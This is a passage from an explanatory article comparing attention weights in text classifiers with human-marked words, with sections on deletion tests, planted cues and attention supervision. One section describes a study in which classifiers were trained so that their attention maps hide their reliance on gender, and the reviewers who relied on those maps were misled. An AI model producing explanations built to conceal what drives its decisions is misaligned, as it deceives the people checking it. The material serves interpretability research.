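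Yet removing these heads reduced the models' accuracy less, on average, than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The match with people was also largely limited to the five patterns, out of eight, in which the odd symbol is the answer. The correlation averaged .47 for those five and .12 for the other three. Pinier and colleagues can't tell whether people looked at the odd symbol because it was unusual or because it was the answer.

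Researchers can also ask a language model to name the decisive words, which bypasses attention. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, did this with Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. They scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which two binary maps agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each map kept its number of marks but placed them at random. For the top two words of the soup review, pₒ is .80 and pₑ is .68, so κ is .375. Token F1 for the same selection is .50, but random selection would score .20 on F1 and 0 on κ. Brandl and Eberle prefer κ for this reason.

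On English movie reviews, kappa was mostly between .4 and .6. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from .12 to .48 depending on the model and the type of abuse. On climate claims, it was .12 to .24, but pairs of human annotators reached only .36 on the same task.

As with Sen and colleagues' networks, a model could agree more with people without classifying better. Gemma 3 was among the models that agreed most with people on the forced labour articles, although its average classification score (F1) of .52 was the lowest of the four. The comparison covers only the texts that each model classified correctly, so Gemma's mistakes didn't lower its measured agreement.

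## Checking whether the model uses the words it attends to

A model uses a word if changing the word would change the prediction. An overlap score can't show this, and all four combinations of overlap and use occur:

- High overlap, words used: Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained a bidirectional LSTM to classify Wikipedia biographies as being about a woman or a man, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. The network put 96.8 percent of its attention on the pronouns and classified every test text correctly. Without the pronouns, its accuracy was 63.3 percent.
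- Low overlap, words used: They then trained the network to keep its attention off the pronouns. The pronouns' share fell below a millionth of a percent, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent.
- High overlap, words not used: Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, edited beer reviews so that the articles ("a" and "the") in the first half had no connection with the label. These articles made up 4.1 percent of the words but received about 12.6 percent of the attention on average. A reference map that marked them would give a ratio of about 3.
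- Low overlap, words not used: Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite movie review classifiers that learned to largely ignore the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". If the attention also falls on the rating, a lexicon map gives a low score, and the low score is right.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace began the dispute in 2019 with three tests of bidirectional LSTMs that had one attention layer. In the first, they deleted each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the output changed, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. On long movie reviews, tau averaged about .30, so the two rankings put about 65 percent of word pairs in the same order. When they replaced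 the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, tau rose by about .375 on average across their datasets.

Their second test shuffled the attention weights of a text 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in output. The third searched for the attention map that differed most from the original while changing the predicted probability by no more than .01. In one negative review, which called a film a waste of time, the attention was on "waste". The search moved the attention to "was", and the output stayed at .01, a confident "negative". Shuffling the weights of this review changed the output by a median of only .006. For many texts in every dataset, the search found maps almost as different from the original as possible.

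However, a tolerance of .01 is stricter for some predictions than for others. Raising a probability from .01 to .02 takes an increase of about .7 in the score from which the network computes it. The same increase would raise a probability of .50 to .67. Changes in attention may therefore seem to have little effect partly because the network is confident in its predictions.

One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital records, where shuffling the attention changed the output a lot for texts that the network had classified as positive. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when attention moves away from them.

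Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. In networks with attention over sentences, they compared removing the largest weight with removing a random one. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the label. In 8 to 12 percent, only removing the largest weight changed it, and in 1 to 3 percent, only removing the random weight did.

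They also removed attention weights one after another until the label changed. Removing the largest weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in every network that mixed information between words or sentences, attention did worse than a ranking by gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight. The gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In networks without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for separately processed words and suggests that much of the problem comes from hidden states that carry information from elsewhere in the text.

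Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative maps. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained network had produced the alternative maps. A network computes its weights with parameters that it learns together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. An average movie review in the dataset has 179 tokens, which the network reduces to a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly lead to the same result.

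To measure how much attention varies by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For records without diabetes, the attention maps varied widely from one network to the next, so the alternative maps that Jain and Wallace had found for these records were less remarkable.

They then trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This worked on several datasets, though the maps were usually less extreme than those from the text-by-text search. To find out whether the new maps were any good, they gave them to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours and has to weight the words as the map dictates. Here are its F1 scores:

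| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

The ordinary LSTM's attention was the best guide on three datasets and nearly tied for best on the fourth. The alternative attention was worse than equal weights on both sets of movie reviews. The ordinary attention weights therefore weren't arbitrary, since they picked out words that are informative about the label.

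This is good evidence that attention can locate informative words, but it doesn't show that the LSTM's own predictions depended on them. The alternative maps may fail as guides because they highlight words whose hidden states contain information from their neighbours, which an LSTM can use but a network that processes each word separately can't.

Later work narrowed the dispute but didn't end it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training models to produce alternative attention worked for classification but not for question answering or for deciding whether one sentence implies another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a very different attention map may be another good explanation. If a review complains about cold soup and a rude waiter, attention can move from one complaint to the other without becoming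 misleading. A researcher can't recognise such cases without knowing which explanations of a text would be reasonable.

### Attention that hides a word

Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention weights can mislead people who rely on them. They trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a useful clue. Three graduate students saw 50 predictions with the original attention highlighted and judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of them. With the altered attention, the students judged that gender had influenced none, although the classifier was just as accurate and still used gender. They rated the altered highlights 2.67 out of 4 for showing what drove the predictions, and the original ones 3.00.

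Information about a word can reach the output by two routes that the attention map doesn't show. In the LSTM that classified biographies by pronouns, the hidden states of neighbouring words carried information about the pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and the network still classified over 99 percent of texts correctly. In a network that didn't mix information between words, training enlarged the pronouns' vectors instead. The layer multiplies each vector by its attention weight, so a very large vector can contribute a lot even with a tiny weight. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero in this network, accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

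The method didn't always work. In a sentiment task where every review had an irrelevant sentence attached, moving the LSTM's attention away from the review lowered accuracy from 76.9 to about 61 percent. BERT kept its accuracy of about 91 percent on the same task. These experiments show that a model can rely on a word while giving it little attention. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, which doesn't penalise attention to particular words.

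Research on language models has since found similar gaps between attention and behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines how a model behaves when told not to use a certain word. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, its mention in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention if the model used the word and 1.2 percent if the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent either way. *Semantic Gravity Wells* describes attention as a "routing" signal, meaning it shows where information can flow from but not what the model does with it.

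### Testing use by changing the words

A direct test changes the text and records the effect on the output:

1. Record the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for the full text.
2. Delete or replace the marked words and record the new probability.
3. Do the same to equally many unmarked words, matched as closely as possible for part of speech, frequency and position. Repeat this with several random choices.
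4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the most attended words in place of the marked ones, and less attended words as the comparison.
5. Average the differences over all texts and compute a bootstrap interval.

If changing the words people marked as decisive affects the classifier's output more than changing the matched words does, the classifier uses the marked words. If changing the most attended words also has a larger effect than changing their matches, attention is some evidence of which words the classifier uses.

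DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores of this kind for highlighted words. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes both as changes in the model's confidence. If p is the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full text, they are

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selected words alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing important words should lower the label's probability. Sufficiency should be close to zero or below, because the important words should support the label by themselves. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score means that the words are more sufficient.

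Suppose the soup classifier gives "negative" a probability of .80 for "The soup was cold but the waiter was not rude", and these probabilities for altered versions:

| Input | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without "cold" and "rude" (marked) | .45 | Comprehensiveness .35 |
| Without "soup" and "waiter" (unmarked) | .74 | Comprehensiveness .06 |
| Without "cold" and "not" (most attended) | .78 | Comprehensiveness .02 |
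| Only "cold rude" | .96 | Sufficiency −.16 |
| Only "cold not" | .70 | Sufficiency .10 |

Deleting the marked words lowers the probability by 0.29 more than deleting the two nouns, so the classifier uses at least one of the marked words. The nouns are an imperfect match for the marked words because the review has no unmarked adjectives. The sufficiency of "cold rude" is negative because the two words are harsher on their own than the full review, in which the reviewer excuses the waiter.

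Deleting several words at once can hide the effect of each. Deleting the two most attended words, "not" and "cold", leaves "The soup was but the waiter was rude" and gives a comprehensiveness of only .02. But suppose that deleting only "cold" lowers the probability to .35, and deleting only "not" raises it to .97. The classifier then uses both words, but their opposing effects can cancel when both are deleted. The test should therefore also change the words one at a time and record the size and direction of each change in probability.

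Deleting words one at a time has the opposite weakness when a text repeats its message. If a review calls the soup cold and the bread stale, either complaint may be enough for a negative label, so removing just one doesn't change the label. Zhou and colleagues use this case to show that the test can make a word look useless when it isn't. They also explain that retraining the model without the word doesn't solve the problem, because the new model may reach the same accuracy with a different word, which is little evidence of what the old one used.

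### The objection that deletion makes unnatural text

Deleting words from a review can leave an ungrammatical sentence, such as "The soup was but the waiter was not." A classifier trained on complete sentences may react to the broken grammar, in which case the change in its output exaggerates or hides the importance of the missing words.

*On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations* (El Zini, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) compares three methods of selecting important words in movie reviews. One method, anchors, looks for words that are enough to determine the prediction, and its selections matched human marks best. But when eight sentiment models received only the selected words, anchors did worst for six of them. BERT's accuracy was 67.3 percent with the words from anchors, 87.6 percent with those from SHAP and 92.6 percent with those from LIME,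 which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of one text.

The words that people found most convincing were thus often the least useful to the model. El Zini and colleagues suggest that disconnected fragments may have misled models trained on full sentences, and that the methods sometimes mishandled negation. Anchors may also have selected fewer words, which would make its fragments harder to classify.

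The simplest answer to the objection is to delete matched unmarked words as well, since this also damages the grammar. If the probability falls by .35 when the marked words are deleted and by .06 when the matched ones are, broken grammar is unlikely to explain the whole difference. This comparison works only if both deletions do similar damage to the grammar. Removing an adjective after "was" breaks a sentence, but removing one before a noun often doesn't.

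Replacing a word keeps the sentence grammatical, but the new word can also affect the output. In "The soup was hot but the waiter was not slow", "hot" is praise, so the output reflects both the new word and the loss of the old one. Averaging over several replacements, including neutral ones such as "red", reduces the new word's effect. A name can be replaced with an unknown person's name, as in the earlier example of the singer.

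Serrano and Smith's method avoids the objection differently, by changing only the attention weights and leaving the text alone. After removing a weight, they rescale the others so that the weighted sum doesn't shrink in a way that didn't occur in training. However, removing the weight on "cold" doesn't remove the information about it in the neighbouring hidden states.

The scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that researchers can greatly raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing a model's accuracy on the task.

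### Planting a word that decides the label

In ordinary texts, nobody knows for certain which words a model uses. A researcher can get around this by planting a cue that determines the label in the training data. The cue's positions then form a reference map that is correct by construction.

Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens to movie reviews and to Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, one token set the label to 0 and another set it to 1. In a harder version, a token affected the label only if a second special token was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens decided the label. They made each dataset 20 percent larger by copying texts, inserting the tokens at random positions and setting the labels to match.

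Two checks confirmed that the models used the cue. On new texts where only the cue determined the label, models trained with the cue classified at least 99.7 percent correctly. Models trained on the original data classified 50 percent correctly, so no other word in these texts indicated the label.

Bastings and colleagues used the cues to test gradients, integrated gradients and LIME, but not attention. Some popular versions of these methods did badly even with the simplest cue, while a gradient method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. The gradient and LIME rankings that researchers often compare with attention therefore need testing too.

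Zhou and colleagues tested attention. They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. Because the labels were random, a classifier could expect to beat chance only by using the articles. A bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97 percent accuracy, so it must have used the articles.

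Yet the articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received only 8.6 percent of the attention, 1.09 times what uniform attention would give them. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, articles sometimes received more attention than the words next to them, but larger peaks elsewhere in the review made this hard to see.

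They then made only half of each review informative. When the decisive articles were in the first half, they made up 4.1 percent of the words and received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, but the standard deviation was 25.7 points. One network put almost all its attention on the decisive articles, but retraining with other random starts didn't reproduce this. A researcher who had trained only that network would have concluded that attention falls on the decisive words.

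The LSTM may have passed the difference between "a" and "the" to neighbouring hidden states, so attention on other words doesn't mean that the mechanism failed, but a reader of the attention map would still look at the wrong words. Models that select words and classify the text from those words alone did much better. In the first experiment, nearly all of them selected almost only articles, except where they had to select more words than there were articles.

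Articles are an unusual cue because they appear throughout a text and any one of them reveals the label. Attention did better in the diabetes records, and it might also do better with a single strong sentiment word. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the planned method finds it. For the attention test, this means planting a cue in the dataset, marking it in the reference map, and running the whole procedure from extraction to score. If the score stays near chance although the model depends on the cue, a low score on the real texts is weak evidence that the model ignores the marked words.

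### Emotional texts without emotion words

Two studies from 2026 raise doubts about the reference map. If a model can recognise emotion in texts without emotion words, a lexicon marks only part of the evidence the model could reasonably use.

For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short texts that convey an emotion only through a situation. One describes a table set for two with an untouched plate, a man's photo and a small urn. Another 96 texts covered the same topics without emotional content. Keeman ran both sets through six versions of Llama and Gemma with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to tell them apart.

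The AUC, computed here over texts instead of words, was .999 to 1.000 in all six models and reached its maximum within the first 9 to 38 percent of the layers. The emotional texts were also more vivid than the neutral ones, so Keeman wrote 24 vivid descriptions of things like watchmaking and cave formations. The probe for the smallest Llama classified none of these as emotional. Telling eight emotions apart was harder without emotion words, with an AUC of .933 to .989, compared with .999 or higher for texts that contained them.

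Keeman also examined attention from the position where the model gives its answer. Most of it went to the start token, punctuation, the word "emotions" in the instructions, and the labels "joy" and "sadness" from two worked examples in the prompt. The pattern was the same whether or not the text contained emotion words, and those words received no extra attention.

However, Keeman's comparison of individual heads shows that some in the middle and later layers did respond to emotion words, giving them a different share of attention in the two sets of texts. The model may also have collected the information at earlier positions before it reached the answer. That would be compatible with the selected heads in Tang and colleagues' study and with the finding by Tak and colleagues (2025), quoted in *AIPsy-Affect*, that attention in the middle layers does go to "emotionally loaded tokens".

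Attention mattered for the task even though the weights at the answer position looked alike. When Keeman switched off attention in layer 9 of the smallest instruction-tuned Llama, accuracy fell by 52.5 percent on texts with emotion words and 91.7 percent on texts without them.

*AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman's follow-up from April 2026, has 192 emotional texts, each with a neutral twin. In one, a man finds papers showing that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In its twin, the papers show regular deposits and a growing balance. Each pair works like a replacement test for a whole situation, because the people, objects and length stay nearly the same while the reason for the emotion is removed.

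These are the texts from the first section that contain fewer lexicon words than their neutral counterparts (6.0 against 7.1 percent). A careful reader of the college fund story would point to the zero balance and the brother's signature, but a lexicon would probably include neither. A model that attended to those phrases would therefore get a lower overlap score than one that attended to an incidental lexicon word. For texts like these, a lexicon map isn't a sound standard for judging whether a model attends to the right evidence.

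Keeman deliberately left out the words that a lexicon would mark, so the case against lexicons is weaker for ordinary reviews and headlines, which often contain emotion words. Keeman also wrote all the texts alone, without a panel of independent readers to confirm the emotions. A probe shows only that the hidden states contain information, which the model may not use for its answer. The attention results come from language models with many layers that were given a prompt and worked examples. A classifier with one attention layer, trained on readers' votes, may behave quite differently.

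One result from *AIPsy-Affect* suggests that smaller classifiers need emotion words to identify an emotion. One such classifier detected emotion in Keeman's texts, which lack emotion words, but named the right emotion in only 5.2 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for a separate set of texts that contained them. The two sets also differ in style, so the missing words may not explain the whole drop. A researcher could test this by adding an emotion word to each of Keeman's texts and running both versions through the classifier.

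## When the classifier is trained to match the marked words

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned only from labels, and researchers used the marked words afterwards to measure agreement. A researcher can also use the reference map during training, by penalising the classifier when its attention falls on unmarked words. This usually raises agreement a lot and changes accuracy little. The agreement score is then much less informative about the classifier, because the classifier was trained to raise it.

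### A penalty for looking elsewhere

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier is from the desired result. Attention supervision adds a second term to it:

total loss = classification loss + λ · attention loss

λ sets how much disagreement with the marks adds to the loss. A common attention loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ tᵢ log αᵢ, where the target tᵢ is word i's value in the reference map divided by the number of marks. For the soup review, the target is .50 for "cold", .50 for "rude" and 0 for every other word.

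With softmax attention, this loss pushes each word's score up or down by an amount proportional to tᵢ − αᵢ. Here is one step for the soup review, if training could change each score directly and only the attention loss counted:

| Word | Weight before | Target | Change in score | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | .35 | .50 | +.15 | .39 |
| rude | .10 | .50 | +.40 | .14 |
| not | .15 | 0 | −.15 | .12 |
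| soup | .12 | 0 | −.12 | .10 |
| waiter | .10 | 0 | −.10 | .09 |

After a single training step, "rude" receives more attention than "soup" and "not", which raises the AUC from .844 to 1. The step also trains the classifier to give less attention to "not".

The classification loss can counteract this, because taking attention away from "not" may reduce accuracy if the label depends on it. But a bidirectional network can easily record the negation in the hidden state at "rude". The attention can then move to the marked words while the label still depends on the same words as before.

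Researchers also use other attention losses. Muscato and colleagues tried the mean squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. In one direction, the divergence mainly penalizes ignoring marked words, and in the other it mainly penalizes attention to unmarked words. The choice of λ also varies widely. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tried values from .001 to 10 and chose among them by classification score on validation texts.

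### A lexicon as the target

Zou, Gui and colleagues (2018) used a lexicon instead of human highlights in an early version for sentiment, *A Lexicon-Based Supervised Attention Model for Neural Sentiment Analysis*. They worried that ordinary attention picks up words that are informative only in one domain, such as the name of an actor whose films get good reviews. They merged four sentiment lexicons into one with 156,242 entries, which covered 96.8 percent of the words in their three review datasets.

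Such coverage would make a map of ones and zeros useless, but their targets were graded. Each word has a sentiment degree d between 0 and 1, the absolute value of its lexicon score, and its target is proportional to exp(3d). A word with the maximum degree therefore gets about 20 times the target of a neutral word. Taking the absolute value removes the sign of the score, so the network has to learn whether a word is praise or criticism. For example, "long" is a complaint in "the long wait" but praise in "long lasting".

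They added the penalty to a network with separate attention over words and sentences, and compared its accuracy with that of two similar networks:

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Ordinary attention | Lexicon-supervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 48.4% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Yelp 2013 | 64.0% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Yelp 2014 | 64.6% | 64.8% | 65.1% |

Supervision raises accuracy by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points over ordinary attention. On IMDB, that means about 18 more of the 9,112 test reviews are classified correctly. Zou and colleagues report no error margins, so these gains could be due to chance.

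They also describe the supervised attention as more interpretable, citing a sentence in which Leonardo DiCaprio "is as charismatic as I've ever seen him". Ordinary attention gave more weight to the actor's name, while supervised attention gave more to "charismatic". They didn't test whether the prediction still depended on the name.

### Sparsity, a rule of thumb or human marks

How much supervision does it take to get plausible attention? Nguyen and colleagues compared three penalties on a two-directional LSTM, using sentence pairs, hate speech and the Yelp reviews that Sen and colleagues' workers had highlighted:

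- Regularisation uses no marks. It penalises the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when attention is spread evenly.
- Partial supervision uses a rule. It sets the target to 0 for most words other than nouns, verbs and adjectives, and weights the rest. For sentence pairs, the weights come from similarity to words in the other sentence. For the other two tasks, they come from how often annotators highlighted the word.
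- Full supervision uses the human highlights of each text. Supervising the softmax weights directly didn't work, so the penalty applied to a separate transformation of the same scores.

All three could raise the average precision of the attention, but they failed in different ways. Regularisation was fragile. On sentence pairs with λ set to .06, the classification F1 fell from .815 to about .793, and in one example the attention shrank to a single word per sentence, "with" in the first and "rug" in the second.

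Full supervision raised agreement without hurting classification on hate speech and Yelp, but it did hurt classification on sentence pairs. Annotators of the sentence pairs had avoided marking words that occur in both sentences. The penalty therefore discouraged attention to words that help determine whether one sentence implies the other.

Partial supervision did not reduce accuracy. It beat full supervision on Yelp but had little effect on hate speech, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. Agreement levelled off at the rule's own score, an average precision of .655 on Yelp and .522 on hate speech, so the attention had learned to imitate the rule, including its mistakes. The rule also took its word weights from human highlights, so the Yelp result relied on more human annotation than it seems.

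The number of LSTM layers mattered more than any penalty. Using three or five layers instead of one improved classification but made agreement harder to obtain with every method. This fits the earlier evidence that mixing makes the hidden states of a text more alike. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the penalties changed which words the network used.

### Hate speech: any head can learn the marks

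Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 English posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. They supervised just one of its 144 attention heads, head 7 in layer 8. The penalty was the mean squared difference between the start token's attention in that head and the marks, and it applied only to offensive and hateful posts with highlights. Here are the results for several weights of the penalty:

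| Weight λ | Span overlap | Token F1 | Classification F1 | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .019 | .122 | .671 | .717 |
| .05 | .397 | .540 | .670 | .714 |
| 10 | .537 | .648 | .683 | .712 |
| 100 | .572 | .678 | .694 | .716 |

Fairness here is an AUC for separating toxic from normal posts that mention an identity group, combined across groups. It barely changed, and classification performance changed by little more than it varies between training runs. Agreement between attention and the marked words rose enormously, but the starting point exaggerates the gain because this head put hardly any attention on those words before. The published token F1 for an ordinary BERT's attention is .497, and its average precision of .778 is slightly higher than the supervised model's .753.

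The choice of head made almost no difference to token F1, which stayed between .648 and .657 when Eilertsen and colleagues repeated the training with each of the 12 heads in layer 8. They rightly present this as robustness. But heads in an ordinary BERT do different jobs, and if each can learn to match the marks equally well, a match is weak evidence of what a head contributes to the label. In each run, the other 143 heads were not penalized for departing from the marks and could carry any other evidence to the output.

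Did the marked words become more important to the prediction? The clearest comparison in the paper involves an older recurrent network that the dataset's creators had trained with and without attention supervision:

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision of attention | .643 | .841 |
| Average precision of LIME | .650 | .685 |
| Comprehensiveness of attention | .278 | .281 |
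| Sufficiency of attention (lower is better) | −.001 | .039 |
| Classification F1 | .614 | .629 |
| Fairness | .653 | .691 |

The attention came much closer to the human marks. LIME's scores, which estimate each word's importance from changes in the output, came only slightly closer. Deleting the most attended words had the same effect as before, and keeping only those words preserved the prediction slightly less well. LIME makes mistakes, but all three results suggest that supervision changed the attention far more than it changed the network's reliance on the marked words. Fairness did improve here.

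The evidence on the supervised BERT's faithfulness is mixed. Its comprehensiveness was worse than that of ordinary BERT attention (.417 against .447), but its sufficiency was better (−.013 against .057). The figures for ordinary attention come from the earlier study. That study's BERT scored .762 on fairness, while Eilertsen and colleagues' own unsupervised BERT scored .717, so differences between the two set-ups could explain the differences in faithfulness.

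On 7,000 Portuguese posts, classification performance again barely changed and agreement rose steeply. The paper describes fairness as stable there too, but supports this with the English subgroup figures. In its Portuguese results, the same measure fell from .920 with a weight of .05 to .869 with a weight of 20.

### Cancer reports: more marks or more reports

Marked words can be used in training without an attention penalty. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) worked with 87,252 pathology reports in which specialists had highlighted the evidence for a cancer's site. They added 96,679 highlighted passages to the training data as separate short texts, each with its report's label. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of additional full reports instead of the passages.

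The passages raised accuracy from 90.0 to 90.4 percent and the additional reports raised it to 90.8 percent. Both additions also raised the share of highly attended words that specialists had marked. The two did about equally well on attention to single words, but the passages did better on attention to phrases. Without the control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the highlights. In preliminary runs, using the highlights as a mask on the attention gave lower accuracy than adding them as texts.

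Metzner and colleagues also deleted every highlighted passage from the training reports and trained a model on what was left. It classified 90.0 percent of complete test reports correctly, the same as the model trained on the full text, and its attention overlapped with the highlights about as much. Pathology reports are long and repetitive, so the rest of a report usually contains enough evidence for the diagnosis. They didn't measure how faithful the attention was or test fairness.

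### Training for use instead of agreement

Brinner and Zarrieß trained a transformer to produce explanations for its labels without using any human marks. Along with a label, the model gives every word an importance value between 0 and 1, which is separate from the attention weights. Training runs two altered versions of the text through the same model, one with the unimportant words faded out and one with the important words faded out. It favors importance values for which the first version still leads to the right label and the second doesn't.

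The comparison model learned its importance values from human highlights. The two datasets were movie reviews and scientific abstracts about invasive species.

| Dataset and training signal | Token F1 with people | Comprehensiveness | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, human highlights | .626 | .638 | .980 |
| Reviews, the model's own output | .544 | .851 | .975 |
| Abstracts, human highlights | .509 | .396 | .730 |
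| Abstracts, the model's own output | .416 | .697 | .777 |

On both datasets, the model trained on highlights agreed with people more than the other model did, but deleting the words it selected changed its predictions less, which gave it a lower comprehensiveness score. The other model was trained for something close to comprehensiveness, so its high score is no more independent than a high overlap with human highlights after attention has been trained to match them. Sufficiency was also close to the other model's training goal, and it favoured that model on the reviews but not on the abstracts (.088 against .005).

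### An explanation network on top of a frozen model

Mihaila left the classifier alone and trained a second network to turn its attention into highlights. For each token, this network receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention from the start token to that token in each of the 12 heads, and the attention in the opposite direction. It has only 417 parameters and outputs the probability that a person would mark the token. Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third:

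| Test task | Random | Last-layer attention | Explanation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie review sentiment | .258 | .327 | .398 |
| Grammaticality | .387 | .353 | .468 |
| Hate speech | .293 | .362 | .473 |

The scores are token F1. The gains on sentiment and hate speech carry over to a task the network never saw, so it learned something general about how attention relates to human highlights. The grammaticality result is less certain, because all twelve competing methods scored below random selection and the network's 95 percent interval extends down to .389. The network ranked first by AUC only on sentiment.

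BERT's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so its accuracy, fairness and use of every word did not change, and only the map did. Mihaila didn't test whether the new highlights were more faithful than the raw attention, and describes them as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" rather than as ground truth.

### Why a high score loses its value as evidence

When a classifier has been trained only on labels, attention on the marked words is a clue that those words may have helped it predict the label. Once it has also been trained to match the marked words, that training is a simpler explanation for the attention, whether or not the words helped.

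Suppose 60 percent of classifiers that rely on the marked words reach a high AUC, compared with 20 percent of those that don't. A high AUC then triples the odds that a classifier relies on them. If supervision brings 95 percent of both groups to a high AUC, a high AUC doesn't change the odds.

A high score on new texts still shows that the classifier has learned to recognise the sort of word people mark, but its decision may not depend on those words. In one of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples, a post uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, and the supervised model correctly labels it as not offensive. Yet 99 percent of the supervised head's attention is on the slur. This makes little sense as an explanation of the label, but more sense if the head has learned to find words that annotators often highlight.

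Less evidence is lost in a network that doesn't mix information between words, unless training enlarges the vectors of the ignored words, as it did in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments.

### The case for explanations people recognise

Some researchers think plausibility is worth training for in itself. Mihaila calls agreement with human marks a "more principled" standard than faithfulness for high-stakes uses, because deletion tests feed the model unnatural texts, other parts of a network can compensate for a deleted word, and nobody knows the true explanation to check against. Nguyen and colleagues want maps that people with little knowledge of neural networks can understand, without extra computation. Eilertsen and colleagues hope such maps will build trust among users of content moderation systems.

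*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a plausible reason can be useful for communicating, helping annotators or suggesting hypotheses. It objects only to treating that reason as an account of what produced the decision.

The plausible map is fine when the reader can check the text. A moderator reviewing a long post benefits from seeing the likely offensive passage highlighted, even if the classifier used something else, because the moderator then reads the passage and decides. Testing whether the highlights help requires a user study, which Mihaila also recommends, because an overlap score can only suggest the answer.

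The argument fails when the reader uses the map to decide whether to trust the classifier. Without supervision, attention on an actor's name or an identity term is a warning sign. Supervision can remove that sign while the classifier goes on using the word. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites Lipton's 2018 warning that explanations optimised to seem plausible can hide a flawed decision process. Attention that matches the marked words also gives the reader no reason to doubt a classifier that has chosen the wrong label. Annotators labelled a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes as hate speech, and the supervised BERT attended to the words they had marked, but its most likely label was still "offensive".

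### What to hold out

A researcher who supervises attention can reserve some of the evidence for testing. If the training target came from one lexicon, the test should use another with a different origin. A model trained on DepecheMood++, for example, should be tested against an NRC lexicon rather than EmoWordNet. The score should cover only words on which the two lexicons disagree, because the ones on which they agree were part of the training target.

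Holding out some entries of a single lexicon also works, as long as the attention loss skips the held-out words and compares only the shares of the remaining words. If the held-out words stay in the target with a 0, training pushes attention away from them.

A classifier trained on human highlights needs to be tested on new texts marked by different annotators, preferably with different instructions. Annotators who follow the same instructions leave out the same words, such as those shared by both sentences in the sentence pairs. The researcher should also avoid checking the attention against an explanation method that helped to train it. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a second stage of training replaces the human highlights with targets that an explanation method derives from the model, so later agreement between that method and the attention wouldn't be independent evidence for either.

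The most important measure to keep out of training is a test of whether the classifier relies on the marked words. The researcher trains a second classifier with λ at 0 and the same random start, then measures how much each classifier's probability for the label falls when the marked words are deleted, and when matched unmarked words are deleted from the same texts instead. If deleting the marked words lowers the probability by .35 without supervision and by .36 with it, supervision has changed the attention map but barely changed how much the classifier relies on those words.
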